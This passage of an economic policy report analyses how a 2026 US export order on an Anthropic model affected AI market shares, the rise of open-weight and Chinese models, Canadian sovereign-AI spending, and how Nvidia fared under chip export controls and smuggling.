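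Price and quality explain OpenAI's gains over the summer better than the restriction does. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about half as much as Fable 5 when both were on sale, and in August OpenAI cut Sol's price by 20%, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Nusca (2026), in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*, took this as the start of a price war. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, Kharazian thought Sol was a very good model that developers increasingly preferred, and that Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and data-retention terms. Kharazian blamed regulators for those terms, but Anthropic had set them before the order.

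Anthropic's own Opus 5, released on 24 July, also competed with Fable 5, the company's best model. It performed nearly as well at half the price and soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. A company that decided against Fable 5 in August could easily have remained a Claude customer.

The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 did OpenAI no visible lasting harm, since growth picked up once the model was on general sale. The publicity may have helped, but a strong model at half the price of its main competitor would have sold well without it.

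Over a longer period, Anthropic gained more market share than OpenAI. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its figures include the months of very fast growth before the order. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the government shifted the market to OpenAI. Both companies were growing slowly by October, when businesses that use Ramp increased their spending on tokens by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

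### The move to open-weight models

Open-weight models have grown much faster than either company, at least in tokens. Estimates of their share vary widely, and two come from other companies that route requests between models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports figures from the cloud company Vercel, and *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from the data company Databricks.

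| Where the figures come from | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, tokens | 31% in early December 2025 | 78% in late November 2026 |
| Vercel, tokens | Under half | 56% in August 2026 |
| Databricks, tokens | 7.3% in July 2026 | 30.9% in November 2026 |
| Menlo Ventures, business usage | 11% in 2025 | 19% in 2026 |
| Ramp, businesses that pay for AI | 6.1% in July 2026 | 6.4% in August 2026 |

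OpenRouter attracts developers who like to shop around, and its figures don't include a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic. Databricks's comparison covers only models it hosts itself. Ramp counts businesses that pay platforms offering open-weight models. Because those platforms also sell closed models, Ramp thinks the true share of businesses using open-weight models is probably lower, though its method also misses companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. For the typical business, Menlo's and Ramp's figures are probably better guides than OpenRouter's.

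Open-weight models account for a large share of tokens but a small share of spending. Closed models still take nearly three quarters of spending on OpenRouter, which means that customers there pay roughly eight to ten times as much per token for them. Menlo puts open-weight models at 4% of business spending. Anthropic can therefore lose a lot of simple, repetitive work to open-weight models without losing much revenue, as long as customers keep paying its prices for harder jobs.

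Cost is the most likely reason for the shift. The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports the platform's estimate that 28% of that drop came from users moving to cheaper open-weight models. OpenRouter gives another reason, that these models became good enough during the year to carry out long tasks by themselves as agents. Some customers may also have wanted a model that the US government can't cut off, but usage figures don't record motives. The Databricks series starts in July, so it can't show whether anything changed in June.

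Most of this demand goes to China. Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens. If that share held in late November, Chinese models handled about 65% of all tokens on the platform. Databricks names four Chinese and three American families of open-weight models in its figures, but none from Europe or Canada. There is therefore little sign that customers leaving American models are choosing suppliers in allied countries.

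In July, Ramp found that businesses paying for AI for the first time still chose the American developers, while the heaviest spenders were buying more open-weight models. That is bad for Anthropic and OpenAI, which get most of their business revenue from those heavy spenders.

### Advice to business buyers

The research firm Gartner noted on the Monday after the order that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using. It thought this would probably happen again, and told clients that operational risk can come from "unpredictable government interventions" as well as from a supplier's own failures, Axios reported.

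Forrester warned American businesses against fleeing to a foreign supplier. A European or Chinese developer has a government of its own, with its own export controls, and Forrester was more worried about the Chinese state's access to data. It saw the real mistake as relying on a single model and recommended several precautions:

- List every piece of software that names one particular model, including products bought from other companies.
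- Build in a way to send the work to another supplier, and test the replacement before it is needed.
- Ask suppliers which models their products use, how they will announce changes and what they will do if a model disappears.
- Try running some models locally, and consider suppliers in other regions as a back-up.

Forrester also expected developers to start asking business customers about their employees' nationality. A customer that can prove which of its users are American might keep its access under a future order like the one in June. But collecting that information raises legal and privacy problems, and it would not help the customer's foreign staff.

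Keeping a second model ready costs money. A company has to test both models whenever it changes its software, and it may lose discounts by splitting its spending. A few weeks on an older model would only be a nuisance for a company that uses it to draft marketing emails, but a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases should have a replacement ready.

Buyers seem to be spreading their spending. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that Databricks data from more than 10,000 organisations show businesses using a wider range of suppliers. But Databricks counts every supplier a company has used since 20 July, so the measure would tend to rise even if nobody's habits changed. For example, a business that tried a second supplier once in August still counts as having two in November.

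The better evidence comes from Ramp, where the share of businesses paying both Anthropic and OpenAI doubled from 8% to 16% in the year to January and had reached at least 28.6% by October. Much of this increase came before the order, as OpenAI's customers added Claude for particular teams and tasks. Using both suppliers gives these businesses some protection against an order aimed at one company, but none against an order covering all American developers, because both are American.

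### National AI in Canada and Europe

After the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned of overreliance on certain models and said it is "never a good idea to have one option". In *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, Hogg (2026) saw a danger for provinces that hoped to profit from the AI boom, because Washington could now switch off the models their data centres might depend on.

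By the end of November, Canada had gone beyond statements, although much of the money is a maximum or a guarantee.

| Date in 2026 | Canadian measure | What the government has committed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Carney's warning about relying on one option | No money |
| 29 October | Investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer | Up to C$1.6 billion for shares |
| 5 November | Plan to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing | Guarantees to attract private investors, with details still to come |
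| 26 November | New rules for a C$1 billion computing fund | Up to 80% of a company's costs with a Canadian-owned provider, or 50% with a foreign company's subsidiary |

Canada is investing about US$1.14 billion in Cohere to reduce its reliance on both the United States and China (Chang, 2026, *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*). The Prime Minister of Canada (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, describes this as a commercial investment and lists Nvidia among the private investors, so an American chip company is helping to fund Canada's alternative to American AI.

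Several of these efforts began before the order. *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (Karadeglija, 2026) notes that Cohere announced its merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha in April. *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes an agreement among four Canadian companies to build domestic AI infrastructure. They announced it on 19 June, a week after Lutnick's letter, so they had probably started negotiating before it.

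The new rules for the computing fund are the clearest change in policy. *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that when the fund opened in March 2025, it paid 67% of a company's costs whether the provider was Canadian or the local subsidiary of a foreign firm. Now a start-up with a C$1 million bill pays C$200,000 if the provider is Canadian and C$500,000 if the provider is the Canadian subsidiary of an American firm. The subsidiary would have to charge 60% less than its Canadian competitor to cost the start-up the same.

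This affects companies that rent out computing power more directly than it affects Anthropic. A government spokesperson said the definition was strictly for this fund, although the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants the government to use similar criteria for federal contracts in general. The order is only one possible cause, because Canada's wider quarrels with the Trump administration had already given it reasons to prefer Canadian suppliers.

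European officials have made similar arguments. The EU's plan for "tech sovereignty", which predates the order, calls for many more data centres and much more chip production. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said Europe should avoid "risky dependencies" on one company or country. Some private investors are moving in the same direction. Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, is backing Cohere and has looked into computing capacity in Canada (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere’s new backer Schwarz Digits is exploring compute capacity in Canada*).

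### The shortage of chips and data centres

None of these countries can replace American suppliers soon. Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate cited in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). The 500 megawatts the government has promised would be a large addition today, but Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, thinks it may be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Smaller Canadian companies struggle to rent existing capacity because data-centre builders prefer customers with strong credit, and Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab said that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price."

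Canada's maximum investment in Cohere equals about three weeks of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on short-term compute alone. Cohere can build useful products for banks and government departments, but it can't match the largest American models on that budget.

Anthropic is also expanding in Canada. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind’s $10B Nova Scotia data centre* that the company will use a 95-megawatt data centre in Nova Scotia that should open in late 2027. The site equals nearly a third of Canada's present capacity. It will bring investment to the province, but it would not protect Canadian users from another order like the one in June, which applied to foreigners wherever they or the computers were.

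Public money for national AI can end up with American companies too. In *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, Shannon (2026), a critic of the policy, points to C$240 million that the government gave Cohere to pay for computing at an Ontario data centre built by the American firm CoreWeave, which uses Nvidia's chips. That grant came before the new rules, under which a foreign subsidiary would get the lower rate of subsidy. Even under those rules, a Canadian-owned data centre will probably buy its chips from Nvidia as well.

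This shortage limits how many foreign customers American developers are likely to lose in the next few years. It protects them less from open-weight competitors, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. An American order could stop future deliveries of chips to Canada, but a Canadian hospital could keep using chips it already owned to run a model it had already downloaded.

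## What chip export controls did to Nvidia

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips since 2022, so there is far more evidence about the effects of chip controls than about those of the 18-day order on two AI models. Nvidia has lost most of its business with Chinese data centres. In the year to January 2026 it probably lost $25 billion to $30 billion of sales there, but its total revenue rose by 65%, mainly because American customers bought many more chips. Other American suppliers that lost Chinese customers to export controls did much worse. People still disagree about whether the controls are creating competitors that will hurt Nvidia later.

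### The rules and the chips Nvidia designed around them

In August 2022 BIS sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. BIS published a general rule in October. It covered chips with both high computing power and very fast links to other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same chips with slower links, and sold them to China legally.

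BIS closed that route a year later. Its October 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed and instead limited a chip's total computing power and its computing power relative to its size. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the products that then needed a licence, including the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. The rule also covered more countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and applied to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated.

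Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but faster memory. Fast memory matters most for running a finished model, so the H20 was quite good at that, though poor for training. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too, and for any other chip that matched its memory or link speed.

Until then, Nvidia had done well commercially by selling China less capable chips, redesigned to comply with the early controls. Its sales to customers based in China doubled, from $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024 to $25.0 billion in the following year.

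### Licences in exchange for revenue

In August 2025 the government granted licences for some H20 sales. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue, but they never published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under these licences, compared with $4.6 billion in the roughly ten weeks before the April licence requirement. A 15% share of the licensed sales would have been about $9 million.

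In February 2026, the government licensed Nvidia to sell small amounts of the H200 to particular Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper family as the H100 and has more than six times the computing power of the H20. Each chip must be inspected in the United States, and Nvidia owes a 25% tariff when it imports the chip. Because the tariff falls on imports, it gives the government a share of the money without taxing exports, which the Constitution forbids. Nvidia warned investors that it might not be able to pass the cost on to customers.

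By late February 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter ending in October. It then stopped shipping them, although it still had American approval, and left China's data centres out of its sales forecast.

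### What the H20 requirement cost

Nvidia reports its revenue by where its customers have their headquarters.

| Fiscal year, ending in January | Total revenue | Customers based in China | China's share | All other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $48.6 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $105.4 billion |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $196.3 billion |

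In the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, the last before the controls, China and Hong Kong provided about a quarter of Nvidia's $26.9 billion of revenue. That share is based on where Nvidia sent its bills, so it isn't strictly comparable with the figures in the table.

The $19.7 billion in revenue from China for fiscal 2026 overstates Nvidia's remaining business there. It includes $4.6 billion of H20s sold before the export licence requirement, and products such as gaming cards. Nvidia also notes that the final customer may be in another country. For example, chips that a Chinese computer maker such as Lenovo builds into servers for a German buyer count as Chinese revenue. Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from data-centre computing in China by January 2026.

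The April 2025 requirement immediately led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could no longer sell and purchases it had already committed to (Nvidia, 2025). It also lost $2.5 billion of planned shipments that quarter, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales but China sanctions take a multibillion dollar toll*, and its adjusted gross margin was 61.0% instead of 71.3%. Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025) reports that Nvidia expected to lose another $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

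Adding the charge to the lost sales would overstate the damage, because much of the charge was the cost of producing chips for those sales, which the lost revenue already includes. Similarly, a baker who spends $4 on ingredients and can't sell a $10 cake is $10 worse off than after a sale, not $14. Nvidia also recovered some of the money by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

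If Nvidia had lost $8 billion of H20 sales in each of the last three quarters of fiscal 2026, it would have given up $26.5 billion over the year, or about 12% of its actual revenue. Its executive bonus plan provides a second estimate. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia reports $215.9 billion in FY 2026 revenue* (2026) says the plan's top revenue goal fell from $190 billion to $160 billion after the H20 controls. Nvidia's actual revenue was nearly $26 billion above the original goal, which it set when it still expected to sell H20s to China.

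### Why revenue kept growing

A chipmaker that can't meet demand loses less from an export ban than the banned customers would have spent, because it can sell some of those chips to others. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia can make 100,000 chips in a quarter, and that Chinese customers want 30,000 and everyone else wants 90,000. A ban reduces its sales by 10,000 chips, to 90,000, even though Chinese customers wanted 30,000. If demand outside China grows to 100,000, the ban no longer reduces the number of chips sold, although Nvidia might have charged more if Chinese customers were also bidding.

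There is good evidence of a shortage. In the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of its annual filing, Nvidia said it expected limited supply to hold back sales of gaming chips in 2026. In August it forecast that revenue would grow by 70% in the next fiscal year, but warned about shortages of memory components (Global News, *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*, 2026). By November it had raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026), which suggests it wasn't worried about finding customers.

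In fiscal 2026 Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China fell by $5.4 billion, while revenue from all other customers rose by $90.8 billion. Customers based in the United States accounted for nearly 80% of that rise. Growth has since accelerated, and Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% on a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion of that revenue, or about 2%.

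But Nvidia could not redirect everything at once. It can use factory capacity to make chips for American customers instead of Chinese ones, but few customers outside China want a finished H20. Some of its products take more than a year to manufacture, so it had probably committed much of its 2025 capacity before the April requirement. Nvidia therefore could not offset most of its H20 losses in the first few months with other sales. Later in the year, it could replace more of the missing Chinese sales with other orders.

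The controls probably cost Nvidia well under $26.5 billion for the year, but nobody outside the company can say how much less. The same controls would cost it far more in a slump, when no other customers would be waiting to buy the chips.

### Companies that couldn't replace their Chinese customers

Most American exporters do not have other customers waiting. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, measured what happened to companies whose Chinese customers BIS placed on its restricted lists. The best known of these lists is the Entity List, which names organisations that American companies generally can't supply with controlled goods without a licence.

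The researchers took 732 Chinese organisations from three BIS lists and used a supply-chain database to find the American companies that sold to them. They compared each supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists. BIS added customers at different times, so the researchers could follow suppliers from three years before a listing to three years after it. Before the listings, the two groups gained and lost Chinese customers at similar rates, which makes it less likely that the suppliers would have done worse anyway.

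The study covered 250 listings that affected 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. Adjusted for general market movements, a supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5% in the 20 trading days after a listing was announced. That is a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them.

The companies' accounts showed damage too.

| Measure | Change at affected suppliers |
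|---|---|
| Revenue | Fell by 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Fell by an amount equal to 25% of its average |
| Cash flow | Fell by an amount equal to 20% of its average |
| Number of employees | Fell by 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Bank loans | Smaller term loans, higher interest rates and shorter repayment periods |

Suppliers lost more business than the rules required. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. The researchers think the suppliers feared that those customers might resell goods to a listed company or be listed themselves. In the three years after a listing, suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries.

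Most of the study's results on revenue and jobs exclude 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This could exaggerate the damage, although the study reports similar but less precise results with those cases included. The $130 billion is an average multiplied by 156, and a few very large companies can dominate such an average. The financial data end in 2022, before the boom in AI chips.

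The controls also affected investors in other companies. In a related study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American stock funds with more money in the affected suppliers had more volatile returns and performed worse.

Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 7% on 16 April 2025, the day after it disclosed the H20 requirement, while the S&P 500 fell by about 2%. Within a month, the shares were back above their price before the fall. The average supplier in the study found no new customers to replace the Chinese buyers it lost. Demand from other customers probably explains much of the difference between Nvidia and that supplier.

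### Did the controls build up Chinese competitors?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued since at least 2025 that the controls could seriously harm the American technology industry. He argues that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which spends the income on better chips. Programmers then learn to write software for Huawei's chips instead of using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and eventually Huawei can offer customers in other countries a complete alternative.

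Nvidia similarly said in its annual report that its absence from China had already helped competitors build bigger groups of developers and customers "to challenge us worldwide". It added that some customers outside China were removing American chips from their products to avoid the rules, and that some foreign governments were encouraging purchases from its competitors. Nvidia would profit from weaker controls, so independent evidence carries more weight.

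The New York Fed study supports the first part of Huang's argument. After a listing, Chinese companies formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. They also seem to have bought more from their existing non-American suppliers. Chinese chipmakers, for example, spent several years buying machines from the Dutch company ASML that they could not get from American companies, until the Dutch government restricted those exports too.

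Huawei's production capacity limits how quickly it can benefit from Nvidia's absence. In June 2025 BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia had just sold an estimated 300,000 to 380,000 H20s in about ten weeks, based on the reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each. Huawei's best chip can do several times as many calculations per second as an H20, so comparing chip counts exaggerates the difference. Even so, if Huawei was already selling everything it could make, removing Nvidia could not have increased its sales much that year. Nvidia's absence could have raised Huawei's prices and encouraged investment in new factories, so Huang's argument is stronger over ten years than over one.

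Huawei's chip output seems to be growing. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. But Huawei still depends on Chinese factories that can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Controls on those machines limit how quickly a Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips can appear, which makes the controls on Nvidia's chips more effective.

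Supporters say the controls slowed Chinese AI. Their best evidence comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Critics answer that DeepSeek still built an impressive model, V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the 2022 rule, so its success is better evidence that the first rule was badly drafted than that chips don't matter.

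Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Critics of the chip controls take this as evidence that they have failed to hold China back, while supporters take it as evidence that they work, because they think China would otherwise be level or ahead. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, since its developers badly wanted chips they could not buy, but nobody has reliably estimated by how much.

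The disagreement is also narrower than it appears in public debate. In his written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that the world should build its AI on American technology, but that America should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country. That would still allow Nvidia to sell China older chips such as the H200. Supporters of tighter controls doubt that older chips are harmless if China can buy enough of them.

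### Pressure from Beijing

China's government has also kept Nvidia out of the market. It has encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips and discouraged them from buying Nvidia's, including those designed to satisfy American rules. When members of Congress proposed tracking features for exported chips, Chinese officials publicly asked whether the H20 had hidden weaknesses, and Nvidia said it did not. A Chinese agency has also announced a plan endorsing energy-efficiency standards for data-centre chips, and Nvidia fears the government could use those standards to exclude it.

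In September 2025 Chinese competition regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which they approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. They found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, as American export controls required.

Not all of Nvidia's lost sales in China were due to the American controls. After August 2025 the company had permission to sell H20s to some customers there but sold very few. Nvidia said it could not make a competitive data-centre chip for China that both the American and Chinese governments would approve.

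The American controls may have made Beijing less welcoming to Nvidia by showing Chinese officials that Washington could cut off the supply of chips. But China already wanted its own chip industry before 2022, so it would probably have favoured Chinese suppliers to some extent anyway. The $2.4 billion of sales in the autumn of 2026 suggests that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips when both governments let them buy.

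### Smuggling and Huang's Senate testimony

Some of Nvidia's chips reach China illegally. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. In its February 2026 annual report, the company had warned investors that reports of smuggling could damage it, "even when unsubstantiated and untrue".

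Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, but the Senate committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warned of a possible "cover-up", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren called the affair a "huge national security scandal", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire (2026), drawing partly on the New York Times, describes its history in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS banned sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, one of Megaspeed's executives transferred it to a new Singapore company. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia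 cloud provider. It had no customers or experience and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer and borrowed billions to buy chips, which suppliers shipped without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that bought from Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. American rules did not stop companies from selling chips to a Chinese-owned firm inside the United States.

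McGuire calls this at least a "massive compliance failure" by Nvidia. Huang testified that he did not believe Megaspeed was sending chips to China, and that to his knowledge Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would send them there. He had a personal relationship with the Megaspeed executive, which gives investigators another reason to check his account. Huang also said no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and introduced Fleet Intelligence software to help detect smuggling.

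Huang would not say how many chips Megaspeed received, and nobody knows how many reach China in total. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. At an assumed $30,000 each, that many chips would be worth $4.2 billion, or about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025.

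Smuggling reduces what the controls cost Nvidia, because the first buyer pays Nvidia for a chip even if it is later smuggled into China. Nvidia's accounts record those sales under other countries, so the company depends more on Chinese demand than the table shows. Stricter enforcement could therefore cost Nvidia money even if the rules stay the same.

Smuggling also weakens both sides' arguments in the long-run dispute. The controls slow Chinese AI less if laboratories can get the chips anyway, and laboratories would not take legal risks and pay middlemen for Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were an adequate substitute.

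### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls again shortly before the hearing. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, a Chinese laboratory that could not buy the chips could rent them in Malaysia. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

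Exporters now also need licences to send the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. McGuire expects Congress to go further by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would put the restrictions on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, into law for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, including ASML's.

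Nvidia published its forecast for the next quarter on 17 November, a day after BIS filed the rule. It expected revenue of about $130 billion, up 12% from the quarter before, with none from computing chips for Chinese data centres. The quarter includes an extra week, which could account for more than half of that growth.

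## How far the comparison with chips carries over to models

The chip controls are an obvious precedent for the June order, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) compared the two within three days of the order. Nvidia kept growing because other customers wanted the chips it could no longer sell in China. A developer short of computing power can also limit its losses by serving other customers, but only if the order still allows it to sell them something. Earlier controls on encryption software and satellites are better evidence of what happens when a product is easy to copy or foreign buyers stop trusting American suppliers.

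### Chips and models compared

A chip that Nvidia has already delivered keeps working after a ban, but Anthropic's customers lost a model while they were using it. This makes a control more damaging to a model developer than to a chipmaker, because the developer's customers learn that their work can stop without notice. But the developer can restore service quickly. Fable 5 was back a day after Lutnick withdrew the order, whereas some of Nvidia's products take more than a year to make.

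Nvidia is paid in full when it sells a chip, while Anthropic earns most of its money gradually as customers use Claude. A ban therefore cuts off a developer's income from existing customers within hours, which is another reason it costs a developer more than a chipmaker. But the developer has no unsold stock to write off. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the company was writing off H20 chips that could not "be sold or repurposed" (Fortune, 2025), although it later sold some of them outside China.

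If an export ban comes early enough, Nvidia avoids paying for the memory and factory time needed to make the chips it can no longer sell. A ban saves a model developer little, because answering one more question takes only computing time, which the developer has often committed to buying years ahead. More of the developer's lost revenue therefore comes out of profit than Nvidia's does.

Models also go out of date faster than chips. Sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 peaked at 791,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to the think tank Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Fable 5 had been out for 45 days when Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5, and the shutdown took up about 40% of that time. A short ban therefore takes up a much larger share of a model's selling life than of a chip's. A permanent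 ban on one model might cost its developer less than a permanent ban on one chip would cost the chipmaker, provided the developer can sell its next model.

Because models are easy to copy, an export control can be less costly to the developer. Someone who buys a chip still needs a factory to make another, but a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their own limits on this practice. A government ban that kept distillers out would protect both companies' future sales, but cutting off a customer such as a French hospital would not.

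Substitutes have the opposite effect. Huawei couldn't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, but a customer who loses one model can often switch to another developer's. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) argues that the reversal of the June order showed how hard it was to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. Those alternatives may have mattered, but Anthropic had also added a safeguard by then, and officials gave a different reason for lifting the order.

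### Redirecting scarce computing power

The clearest example of a seller redirecting its capacity is Nvidia in early 2026. It had made about 250,000 new H200s for China but was still waiting for Beijing to approve imports. In March it reportedly moved the capacity it had used for those chips to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American customers wanted.

The Institute for Progress estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s, because both use the same scarce memory. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, the H200s would bring Nvidia as much revenue as the B200s would at $36,000 each. The estimate applies only during a severe shortage, when memory suppliers can't produce any more.

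A developer can do something similar with its computers. Suppose, with invented figures, that its best model occupies 1,000 chips and earns $1,000 an hour. After a ban, customers move three quarters of their work to an older model that has half the price and needs half as many chips. That work earns $375 an hour and occupies 375 chips, leaving 625 idle. If other customers are waiting to use the older model at the same price, the idle chips earn another $625 an hour and the developer loses no revenue. If nobody is waiting, it loses $625 an hour, or 62.5% of its revenue from those chips.

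The central estimate of Anthropic's June loss, $164 million, also assumes that no customers were waiting for computing power. Anthropic was short of computing power, so it probably lost less, because it could use the freed chips to serve waiting customers. But some of those customers may have been subscribers, who wouldn't have paid more for extra use, and Fable 5 may have earned more per chip than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic could also have used spare chips to train its next model, which would help later sales but not June's.

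Nvidia could also sell the same kind of chip to a different customer, because it can usually tell a buyer in Texas from one in Shanghai, although smugglers sometimes fool it. Anthropic couldn't do this with Fable 5 because it couldn't identify the Americans it was still allowed to serve. It could only switch its computers to running other models.

An order that stopped sales of every Claude model would have removed even that option. Anthropic could have used its computers for research or tried to rent them to another company, perhaps a competitor. But it could not have saved the computing time for later, whereas Nvidia can keep an unsold chip in a warehouse.

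Economists' estimates of what export controls cost a country can understate the loss to a single developer. *Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000), a report for Congress, put the loss to the American economy at only 5% to 35% of the lost export sales, because workers and factories can make something else. Elwell noted that lost sales may still be a good measure of the cost to a particular industry. If Anthropic's customers all move to OpenAI, the American economy may lose very little, but Anthropic loses the sales.

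### A ban on China or on all foreigners

China and Hong Kong provided about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue before the chip controls, but a ban on selling models there would cost the leading American developers very little. Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and OpenAI doesn't offer its own service in mainland China.

Nvidia's record is of little use for predicting the effect of a control on all foreigners, because the government never stopped Nvidia from selling to ordinary customers in Germany or Japan. If foreigners provided 40% of Anthropic's revenue (an invented figure), losing them would have cost the company up to $6.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could have recovered some of that by serving more Americans, as Nvidia did, but it would have needed a great many of them.

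### Encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The US government classed encryption as a munition because it wanted to keep strong encryption away from the people its intelligence agencies spied on.

In 1992 the National Security Agency agreed to faster export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) says that a personal computer could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. Breaking a 56-bit key would take about 65,000 times as long.

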